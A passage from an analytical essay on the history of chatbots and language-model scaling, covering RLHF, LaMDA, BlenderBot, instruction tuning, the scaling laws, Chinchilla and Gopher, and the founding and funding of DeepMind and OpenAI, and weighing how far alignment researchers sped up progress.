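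The answers about leadership are based on what the developers said they were trying to do. The answer for ChatGPT is "partly" because Schulman's motives were mixed. Every system known to have used RLHF had alignment-motivated people among its leaders, and none of the other systems did.

### Google's chatbots

Google had built a chatbot called Meena by 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, mostly from social media conversations. Judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79 per cent on the two measures and people averaged 86 per cent. The gap was small, but the test covered only casual conversation, not tasks such as drafting a letter or explaining a tax form.

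Its successor, LaMDA, had up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explain how Google improved it without RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with the model, and other crowdworkers marked each reply as sensible or not, specific or not, interesting or not, and safe or not. The researchers then trained LaMDA to predict these marks as well as to write replies. When someone sends it a message, LaMDA drafts several replies, discards any that it predicts people would call unsafe, and sends the one with the highest value of

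3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that a reply would get that mark. Suppose a user says "I love Eurovision" and LaMDA drafts two replies. "Me too" would make sense almost anywhere, so it might get probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, for a total of 2.95. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" might get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 3.8, so LaMDA would send that one.

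The researchers also used the predictions to pick out 800,000 good turns of dialogue from 2.5 million in the original training data, and trained LaMDA to imitate them. Then they taught it to check its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator by having it imitate crowdworkers who had done the same.

LaMDA therefore had something close to the first two steps of RLHF, human judgements and a model that predicts them, but Google used the predictions to choose among drafts rather than to train LaMDA by reinforcement learning. Google also asked people to mark replies one at a time. For Sparrow, DeepMind asked people to choose the best of several replies, a difference that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) mention in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

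The missing reinforcement learning step may have mattered less for quality than for cost. WebGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor at OpenAI, also did best without reinforcement learning. Its strongest version wrote 64 answers and showed the one that a reward model scored highest. But a company using this method has to pay to generate 64 answers to every question. With RLHF, most of the extra computation happens during training, which is a large advantage for a free product with millions of users.

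Google's researchers had also learned that training a model on human judgements could be a cheaper way to improve it than making it bigger. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that without this training, a model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to make sense as often as LaMDA did. They published this in the same month that OpenAI released InstructGPT. They remarked that their safety work could be seen as "a process for AI value alignment, at a high level", but they were concerned with harmful suggestions and unfair bias, and based their rules on Google's published principles. A company could clearly come to use this kind of training without worrying about superintelligence.

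Google had several reasons not to release LaMDA. Its researchers said the model was still far below human performance on safety and on supporting its claims. Known sources supported only 73.2 per cent of its replies that made claims about the world, a serious weakness for a company that people rely on to look things up. Models of this size were also expensive to run. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the company had more reputation to lose than a small start-up. Outsiders often add that a chatbot threatened Google's search advertising, which is plausible but harder to establish.

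The worry about reputation turned out to be reasonable. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, with an advertisement in which Bard made a false claim about a space telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about 100 billion dollars in market value in a day. Google had announced Bard only ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it already had most of what it needed. But Google probably would not have gone first, because it had kept a working chatbot from the public for almost two years and changed its mind when a competitor succeeded.

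### Meta and Character.AI

Meta was less cautious, and in August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT, it put BlenderBot 3 on a web page open to any adult in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, that could search the internet and remember facts about its users. People could rate each reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Reporters soon got it to criticise Mark Zuckerberg and to say that Donald Trump was still president, and the public mostly lost interest.

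Before the launch, Meta had compared several ways of learning from human feedback, such as thumbs up or down, written comments and corrected replies. BlenderBot 3 learned by imitating corrections, including better search queries when it had searched for the wrong thing. Raters called 65 per cent of its replies good, compared with 43 per cent for its base model with examples in the prompt. The researchers knew that people could be asked to rank replies instead, because they cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers as examples. Meta therefore chose another method even though it had a large model, a chat page, a stream of feedback and a published recipe for RLHF. This counts against the view that a company in that position would have adopted RLHF as a matter of course.

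A worse base model and a different purpose could explain BlenderBot 3's failure, so RLHF might not have saved it. The base model had trained on about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Google's collection for LaMDA contained 2.81 trillion. Meta had also trained BlenderBot 3 largely on conversations meant to show personality and empathy, and it was better suited to keeping people company than to doing their work. But its failure does show that a large model and a free chat page were not enough to make a chatbot succeed.

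Meta tried again on 15 November 2022 with Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers that could write encyclopedia articles and summarise research. Scientists quickly posted examples of confident nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. ChatGPT also invented references but stayed online, so inaccuracy alone can't explain why Galactica was withdrawn. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, which invited people to judge it by a stricter standard than a chatbot in a research preview.

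Character.AI is better evidence that someone else would have found a market for chatbots. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on LaMDA and left Google in 2021 after failing to persuade it to release a chatbot. They opened their own to the public in September 2022. Users could talk to invented characters or imitations of famous people, and many spent hours doing so. In March 2023 investors valued the company at a billion dollars, although by then ChatGPT had made them much more interested in chatbots.

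By the autumn of 2022, people with no connection to alignment research had built and released a popular chatbot, Character.AI. They built it for entertainment, though, where making things up is a smaller problem than it is in an assistant. Character.AI might have moved into general assistance if OpenAI had not done so first, but we don't know how close its model was to being good enough.

### Following instructions without human rankings

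Google had a second piece of the technology in 2021, a method called instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained LaMDA's base model on 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and answering questions. They rewrote the tasks as instructions, for example by asking the model to translate a sentence into French, and called the resulting model FLAN.

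The researchers tested whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general by giving it types of task that they had left out of its training. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt. Versions trained on the same tasks without the instructions did much worse, so practice at the tasks was not the main cause of FLAN's improvement. Training with instructions helped only large models, and made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task. It added less than 2 per cent to the number of training steps.

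Wei and colleagues wanted a model that people could use without first writing out examples, and said this would bring language models to a broader audience. They gave no alignment reasons for this goal, which ChatGPT more or less achieved.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) described T0, a similar model from an open research project that used a French public supercomputer. T0 had only 11 billion parameters but often outperformed models many times its size, and its developers released the model and their collection of prompts. Two groups had found nearly the same method within weeks of each other, so the discovery of instruction tuning did not depend on either one.

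The method came fairly close to what OpenAI had. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, raters liked the resulting models about as much as they liked GPT-3 with good examples in its prompt. OpenAI's supervised model did better, probably because its training examples were closer to what customers wanted.

OpenAI already had customers, so it knew what they wanted. Google could have found out by selling access to a model or by paying people to think up requests, but at first it mainly added more academic tasks to its training data. It trained its later Flan-T5 models on 1,836 of them, according to *POSQA* (2023), a study of how well language models compare the sizes of objects. OpenAI also gained some of Google's experience. Liam Fedus, whom Wei and colleagues thank for help with debugging, later worked on ChatGPT.

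### Human feedback outside alignment circles

The idea behind RLHF is older than OpenAI. In 2008 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watched a program play a game such as Tetris and pressed buttons to praise or criticise its moves. The program learned to predict the person's reactions and chose the move with the best predicted reaction. Knox and Stone wanted to let people who couldn't code teach machines.

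People find it hard to praise single moves consistently, and a few years later researchers in France and Germany began asking them to compare whole attempts at a task instead. This work became known as preference-based reinforcement learning. By 2012 it had the central loop of RLHF, in which a program attempts a task, a person says which of two attempts was better, and the program uses the answers to work out what to aim for.

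Christiano and colleagues made this loop work on much harder problems in 2017. Earlier systems had handled small problems, often using a short list of features picked by hand. Their reward model was a neural network, so nobody had to choose the features in advance. Humans also had to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. This was an important engineering advance, but other researchers who knew the earlier work and had modern neural networks could have made it too.

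Others were also applying human feedback to language. Shuster and colleagues cite papers from 2016 and 2019 on chatbots that learned from their users' comments and reactions. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues, working mainly at MIT, used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on signs that users were enjoying a conversation, such as positive wording and longer exchanges. They also penalized the chatbots for drifting from the starting model, a technique that later became part of RLHF. Jaques had first tried this penalty with researchers at Google on a program that composed melodies, and OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models credits her work for it.

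An even closer parallel appeared in September 2019, the same month as that OpenAI paper. Florian Böhm and colleagues, a group centered on the Technical University of Darmstadt, trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 summaries, then used reinforcement learning to train a program to write summaries. The two groups had arrived at nearly the same method independently, which is the best reason to believe Christiano's claim that somebody would have tried reinforcement learning on language models.

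Böhm's group had the idea but no model like GPT-3, and companies that did have such models showed little interest in its paper. Google had researchers who understood reinforcement learning, a model that predicted what people would think of LaMDA's replies, and a penalty that one of its collaborators had helped to develop, but its own research division did not combine them into a chatbot trained with RLHF in the three years before ChatGPT.

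### The three assistants that used RLHF

Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI did combine them, but not independently. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Irving brought his experience from OpenAI to DeepMind. Glaese and colleagues cite OpenAI's papers on summaries and InstructGPT as models for their cycle of collecting judgements and retraining.

They added ideas of their own, giving Sparrow 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human and not making threats, and paying people to try to trick it into breaking one particular rule at a time. These attempts succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. People also preferred Sparrow to versions that relied on a prompt or on supervised fine-tuning alone. Its base model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and rarely wrote anything the researchers considered harmful unless users provoked it. This suggests a laboratory could have got quite far with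 a good base model and a carefully written prompt.

DeepMind did not release Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues warned that the rules needed much more work before anyone used them in practice, and in January 2023 Hassabis told *TIME* that the company was considering a private test later that year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned DeepMind and so had a way to train a chatbot with RLHF, but largely because Irving had moved to DeepMind.

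Anthropic was probably closest to having a replacement for ChatGPT. It said in a March 2023 statement of its views on safety that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It didn't want to speed up AI progress, and it began offering Claude to customers only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

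Anthropic's decision to wait let OpenAI win users and fame that might have gone to Anthropic. It delayed the public's discovery of chatbots by only about half a year, since ChatGPT arrived that November. One careful company can't hold a technology back for long if another company has it too. *What just happened?* therefore calls ChatGPT's launch "a colossal coordination failure within the community", since the companies most likely to have taken OpenAI's place might in principle have agreed to wait.

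### How long the wait would have been

If OpenAI alone had stopped working on language models at the start of 2022, another company would probably have released a similar chatbot soon afterward. Anthropic already had an assistant, or was about to, and it needed money to train larger models. It might have released Claude in 2023 even without a competitor to follow. This is a good argument that OpenAI was replaceable, but it does little to show whether alignment researchers were, because Claude was also their work.

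To judge their importance as a group, we have to imagine that none of them had worked on training chatbots, and ask what Google, Meta and Character.AI would have done. It helps to assume that models as good as GPT-3.5 would still have existed.

On one reading, others would have built a similar chatbot within about a year. Google had conversational ability, instruction tuning and a way to rank replies, all built on the same base model. Character.AI's founders, tired of Google's caution, had left and released a chatbot themselves. In a 2023 online discussion, one commenter guessed that Google and others had been about six months from releasing their own chatbots.

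The other reading gives more weight to what these companies did. OpenAI had published its first results on RLHF for language models in 2019 and the full InstructGPT recipe by March 2022. Meta read the recipe but built BlenderBot 3 without it. There were a few exceptions outside the big companies. In October 2022, for example, an open-source group called CarperAI announced that it would train a public model in the style of InstructGPT, but that was a copy of OpenAI's work. If companies were this slow to use a method that others had already tested, they might have taken several years to develop it from the academic papers.

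Another commenter in the 2023 discussion guessed that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later. That estimate is too high for the question here, because the commenter also assumed that nobody at OpenAI had bet on making GPT-2 much larger.

After ChatGPT came out, others copied it quickly. In March 2023, the Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot and listed RLHF among its methods. The same month, Stanford researchers made a small assistant called Alpaca for less than 600 dollars by training one of Meta's models to imitate davinci-003. In April, volunteers released Open Assistant with their own collection of human rankings. In July, less than eight months after ChatGPT and about 16 months after the InstructGPT paper, Meta released Llama 2, whose chat version was trained on more than a million human comparisons.

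So the method was not very difficult for a large company. Meta had no reason to think it was worth the trouble until ChatGPT provided one. Christiano was partly right to expect that companies would take up RLHF once it mattered to their earnings. But they learned that it mattered from a product that used it, and they had OpenAI's papers to work from. With neither, they would have needed longer than eight months. Even the 16 months that Meta took is probably too low an estimate, because ChatGPT sped up its work in the last part of that time.

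For a chatbot about as useful as ChatGPT, however it was trained, the evidence fits a delay of one or two years better than a few months or five years. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the large base models would have existed anyway. A decent assistant that relied on imitation and ranking could have arrived sooner, because Google and Character.AI already had most of what it required.

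## Who scaled up language models, and why

The estimate of one or two years for a rival chatbot assumed that large base models would have existed anyway. In early 2018 it was far from obvious that anyone should use a supercomputer to predict text, but by mid-2020 OpenAI had done so with GPT-3. Christiano called the involvement of safety-motivated people in that decision the big argument for a harmful effect.

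### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

OpenAI announced the first GPT in June 2018. It had 117 million parameters and was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. Alec Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever wrote the paper describing it. They wanted a model that they could easily adapt to tasks such as answering questions. None of them was working on alignment at the time.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, 13 times as many as GPT-1, and learned from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford is again the first author, but the list now includes Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety work, next to Sutskever at the end. The list shows that Amodei took part, but not what he did. According to *What just happened?*, he pushed for the larger model and justified it largely by saying that alignment research needed it.

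Radford and Sutskever also had an ordinary reason to keep scaling up. Larger versions of GPT-2 did better on nearly every test, and even the largest had not learned all it could from its training text. Anyone who wanted a better language model could see that a larger one was worth trying.

Amodei had believed in scale for some time. *AI and Compute*, which he and Danny Hernandez published in May 2018, found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Ngo also mentions an unpublished document from around 2018 in which Amodei argued for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly the idea that the amount of computation and data matters more than clever design. Amodei has since talked about the document in interviews, so his belief is well attested, though his reasons for acting on it are harder to establish.

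OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 for nine months because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the model, two graduate students from Brown University released their own version, which took about $50,000 of cloud computing. At this size, others with enough money could quickly erase almost all of OpenAI's lead.

### What Amodei and Irving wanted from larger models

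Karen Hao interviewed Amodei in 2019, between GPT-2 and GPT-3. *What just happened?* quotes a passage from her book in which he says he wants a language model strong enough that "we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". The book came out in 2025, but he gave the interview while OpenAI was deciding what to build, so hindsight can't have shaped his answer. He was talking to a reporter, though, and had good reason to choose an attractive explanation.

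The explanation makes technical sense, because the RLHF team was then working with a GPT-2 model that mostly copied sentences when asked for summaries and could not have discussed ethics.

Irving's explanation comes from a later interview, in Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book. He remembers that the team struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". An essay he published with Amanda Askell in February 2019, within days of the GPT-2 announcement, partly supports him. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they wanted to test debate on questions about human values, but no machine could argue about them in ordinary language, so they proposed experiments with people in the machines' place. A researcher with this problem would welcome a better language model, but some of the research could go ahead without one.

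Ngo adds that, as he understands it, Amodei was trying to increase OpenAI's lead over China. This is the weakest of the claims about Amodei's reasons, because Ngo presents it only as his understanding, names no source, and joined OpenAI after GPT-3. Both reasons could be true, since someone who worries about how people will use AI may also worry about which country gets it first.

Christiano denies Mallaby's claim that he favoured scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI. The denial is Christiano's own account, given several years later, though he is the person most likely to know. The GPT-3 paper thanks Irving and Christiano for early discussions of language model scaling, which is consistent with their having argued either for or against it.

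### Who led GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, ends with a list of who did what. According to that list, Amodei designed and led the research. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would show further gains, and Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling up models of this kind. Radford was the first to show that a language model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

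OpenAI's RLHF team was not a separate safety group, but overlapped considerably with the team that scaled its language models. Five of the eight people who wrote OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper eight months later: Daniel Ziegler, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Radford and Amodei. Radford hardly counts as an alignment researcher, though, and joining an RLHF project doesn't prove anyone's motive.

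Amodei's leadership also made a practical difference. Ngo credits him with the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. In the same month as the GPT-3 paper, Microsoft, which was paying for much of OpenAI's computing, announced a machine with 10,000 graphics chips. In 2019, Nvidia had used only 512 V100s to train what was then the largest model of the GPT-2 type.

### The scaling laws

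OpenAI's researchers had measured how language models improve with size, which made building a model so much larger than GPT-2 less of a gamble than it looked.

They measured this by a model's loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. If a model always gave the right token a 10 per cent chance, its loss would be 2.30. A perfect predictor's would be zero.

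Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, a curve on which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the result by the same factor. For computation, the law is

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

where C is the computation in petaflop/s-days, divided in the best way between a larger model and more training. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11 per cent. The last column below converts the loss back into a typical probability for the right token.

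| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Loss under the formula | Typical probability of the right next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |

At this rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. But small gains in the probability of each token multiply over a passage. A model trained with 1,000 petaflop/s-days instead of 100 would assign a typical 100-token passage about nine billion times the probability.

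Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for parameters and data. Doubling the parameters, with enough text to train on, cut the loss by 5 per cent. The model's shape hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3 per cent of that of GPT-2's design, which had 48 narrower layers. A company could therefore expect to improve its models by spending more money, without first finding a better design.

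The law had been established only for models like those in the experiments, and GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest of them. OpenAI reported that the trend continued, with small deviations, over another hundredfold increase in computation. It later used such forecasts in its planning. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. By then the formula included a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, since even a perfect model can't always predict a writer's next word.

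Loss is an imperfect guide to a model's usefulness, because particular abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition, which the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got right about 8 per cent of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 per cent. The paper also argues that predictable improvement helps drive the rapid development of such models by making large investments less risky. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown, who had measured the scaling laws, co-wrote this account of the laws' effect on the industry.

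### Why OpenAI's researchers studied scaling

Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked with OpenAI, wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) with nine people at the company. Amodei provided guidance throughout, according to the paper's list of contributions. The abstract and introduction present the work as a study of what language modelling performance depends on, and don't mention safety.

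Their careers suggest that some of them were thinking about safety. By 2022 half of the authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and Tom Henighan) were at Anthropic. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), a later paper of the same kind, acknowledges some support for Kaplan from Open Philanthropy. Neither fact establishes why they did the measurements in 2019, because people join a company for many reasons and the acknowledgement concerns a different paper.

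A commenter reported that OpenAI waited about six months to publish the results. If that is right, OpenAI had them by about the middle of 2019 and could use them to plan GPT-3 while its competitors could not. Keeping the results quiet would have both slowed other companies down and protected OpenAI's lead, so we can't infer from the delay alone whether the company acted out of caution or for commercial advantage.

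### The correction from DeepMind

The 2020 paper was wrong about how to divide additional computation between a larger model and more text, and the error affected what companies built. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a laboratory with ten times as much computation should make its model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise in March 2022 with more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* states the rule as doubling both model size and data for every fourfold increase in computation. With ten times the computation, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

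To test this, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better on most tests and took much less computation to run.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, OpenAI could have used the same computation to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better than GPT-3.

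Hoffmann's team blamed part of the discrepancy on Kaplan's team's schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. The schedule suited long runs, so losses recorded partway through were worse than those from runs planned to stop there. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the discrepancy to two other choices: Kaplan's team did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and it worked with small models.

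The error doesn't undermine the main finding, that more computation reliably lowers the loss. But the error encouraged companies to compete on the number of parameters, and for two years they built models too large for the amount of text they used.

### Scaling outside the alignment field

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured returns to scale before OpenAI did. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. It also reported that better model designs lowered the whole error curve but didn't make it steeper. The researchers wanted to improve accuracy and help engineers plan their computing systems.

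The Baidu paper came more than two years before OpenAI's. It concentrated on how error falls with more data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used transformers and worked out how best to use a fixed amount of computation. That was a real advance, especially for managers deciding how large a model to train. But the Baidu researchers, who were trying to make better products, had made the basic discovery first.

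Amodei may have picked up the idea at Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition before joining OpenAI. He and his colleagues there reported in 2015 that ten times as much training data cut the error rate by about 40 per cent. Baidu's commercial laboratory also trained several of the people who scaled up language models at Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. Of Hestness's eight co-authors, Mostofa Patwary went on to help build Megatron-LM at Nvidia, and Heewoo Jun worked on OpenAI's later scaling laws. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou worked on T5 at Google, where Narang later helped lead PaLM.

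The table compares OpenAI's models with other large models of the period. It leaves out models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, because their sizes aren't comparable.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
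| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |

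Other companies overtook OpenAI in model size during this period. Google had a larger model than GPT-1 within four months, and Nvidia had a larger one than GPT-2 within six. By February 2020, three companies had announced models five to eleven times the size of GPT-2.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Google didn't need an alignment argument to scale up language models. Nvidia sells the chips that large models run on. Microsoft said that sharing one large model across many tasks was more efficient than training a new model for each. Google's T5 researchers, citing Sutton's bitter lesson and the Baidu paper, tested how best to use four times as much computation. They found that a larger model usually helped somewhat more than longer training alone. In October 2019, Microsoft researchers published a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips, with a stated target of a trillion parameters. All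 this work was finished or well under way before OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020.

These companies weren't entirely independent of OpenAI, because Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model followed GPT-2's design. But Google had its own line of work going back to 2016, when Noam Shazeer and others trained a language model with about a billion parameters. If alignment-motivated people had never worked on language models, others would very probably still have reached 10 or 20 billion parameters by about 2020. OpenAI's next step, to ten times the size of Turing-NLG in three months, is the one that needs explaining.

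### How Gopher started

DeepMind's first very large model is a clearer example of what one alignment researcher could change. Mallaby, quoted in *What just happened?*, writes that Irving's arrival from OpenAI "tipped the balance". Irving could not reveal what he had seen there, but he knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times as large as GPT-2.

Irving also had to answer an objection of principle from Hassabis, who thought that language alone was of limited value because a model that only reads has no contact with the things words refer to. Irving had written a paper at OpenAI called "Language Is Enough", and he repeated its argument to his new colleagues. He said that people do have contact with the world and their writing preserves much of what they have learned from it, so a model could learn this by reading.

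Ngo's account of Irving's role agrees with Mallaby's. The two may share sources, but the Gopher paper offers some separate support. Its first author is Jack Rae, who started the project with Irving, and its last author is Irving. The last position usually goes to a senior leader of the project. According to the paper, DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, a year before announcing it.

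DeepMind did a little more language research than Ngo remembers. In November 2019, Rae and colleagues there published a language model designed to handle long books, whereas Ngo recalls that in 2018 and 2019 the only people at DeepMind who worked on language did so in game-like environments. Irving therefore found at least one colleague who already knew how to train such models, and he gave DeepMind a reason to train a far larger one.

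This fits Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, in which Ben Cottier studies how models like GPT-3 spread. He concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but seemed to lack the insight that such models would be so useful and that scaling would improve them so predictably. Irving brought this insight with him.

DeepMind would soon have had the evidence for scaling anyway, because OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3 in May. Without Irving, DeepMind might have started some months later, as other companies did after reading about GPT-3, so he probably brought Gopher forward by no more than that. His indirect effect may have been larger, because the group that built Gopher went on to produce Chinchilla, which showed the industry how to get better models from the same amount of computation.

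### How far behind the others were

If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-2, another company might have reached 175 billion parameters nearly a year and a half after GPT-3 did. This estimate extrapolates from other companies' largest models, which doubled in size in about six months from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG. At that rate, the 3.4 more doublings needed to match GPT-3 would have taken until the autumn of 2021.

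Computation is a better measure than size, since a large model with little training isn't very useful. By OpenAI's count, Google used 382 petaflop/s-days to train the largest T5, and OpenAI used 3,640 for GPT-3. If the computation in Google's largest runs had doubled every six months, Google would have matched GPT-3 around the middle of 2021, about a year after OpenAI. At the faster rate Amodei and Hernandez had measured, Google would have matched it in the autumn of 2020, a few months after OpenAI.

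However, companies don't automatically follow trend lines. If Google and DeepMind mainly lacked a reason to believe in larger models, as Rethink Priorities suggests, they might have stayed at 10 or 20 billion parameters for some time. Google had plenty of chips and knew from May 2020 that GPT-3 worked, but it announced LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, a year later and PaLM almost a year after that. Some of this delay may have come from announcing models late, as with Gopher, but a company without GPT-3's example is unlikely to have moved faster. A lag of one to two years therefore seems more likely than one of a few months.

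This is the lag if OpenAI had not existed. If it had existed without its alignment-motivated staff, the lag would have been shorter, because Radford and Sutskever would still have been there. They had GPT-2's results and had long believed in scale, so they would almost certainly have trained something larger. But Amodei organised the project, and Kaplan and McCandlish supplied the forecast that made it look like a safe bet. Without them, Radford and Sutskever might have trained a 15-billion-parameter model first, as the rest of the industry did, and asked for 10,000 chips only after seeing the results.

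## Who paid for the laboratories, and why they were founded

Gopher and GPT-3 needed thousands of chips. By 2020 Google was paying for DeepMind's chips, and Microsoft was paying for many of OpenAI's. Both laboratories had started with much smaller sums from rich individuals, several of whom took Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings about AI seriously.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, with a discussion of the dangers of AI. According to *What just happened?*, he was an early member of the LessWrong community and gave talks warning about AGI before he helped to found DeepMind. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease.

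DeepMind's first money came through the same community. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had helped start the conference and was one of the institute's main donors. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. According to *Genius Makers*, a history of modern AI by the journalist Cade Metz, Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked to Thiel about chess at a party instead of asking him for money. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, later invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind.

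Hassabis has said that they needed an investor who could afford to lose a few million and who liked extremely ambitious projects. Few people fit that description in 2010, when most AI researchers avoided talking about human-level machines. The introduction may well have saved DeepMind a long search, though its founders were able enough that they would probably have found someone eventually.

Jaan Tallinn, who had made his fortune as an engineer at Skype, also invested early in DeepMind. He had become interested in AI by reading Yudkowsky, and later gave millions to research on existential risks. He hoped to push AI companies towards safety by investing in them, but told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he thought he had failed. Musk invested too. His biographer Walter Isaacson writes that he put in $5 million to monitor what DeepMind was doing.

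The investors bought shares rather than donating, and the shares paid off when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million. Legg's worry also did not represent the whole company. Hassabis had wanted to build thinking machines since he was young, largely for what they could do for science, and Ngo remembers him holding almost all the executive power by 2018. Legg had recently set up both the technical safety team and the team that built the virtual world Gaia. Ngo says both had trouble hiring because they took AGI much more seriously than the rest of DeepMind did.

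DeepMind became very expensive only after Google bought it. In 2019 it lost £477 million, about 340 times Founders Fund's initial investment, and Google's parent company covered the loss. Thiel and Tallinn helped get DeepMind started, but Google paid for nearly everything it built, including Gopher.

### Why Musk and Altman started OpenAI

The sale alarmed Musk, who had tried to arrange a rival bid. He has often said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" during an argument, for putting people ahead of machines. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the same book in a February 2015 blog post and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

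Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world but the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. A month later he sent Musk a plan to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

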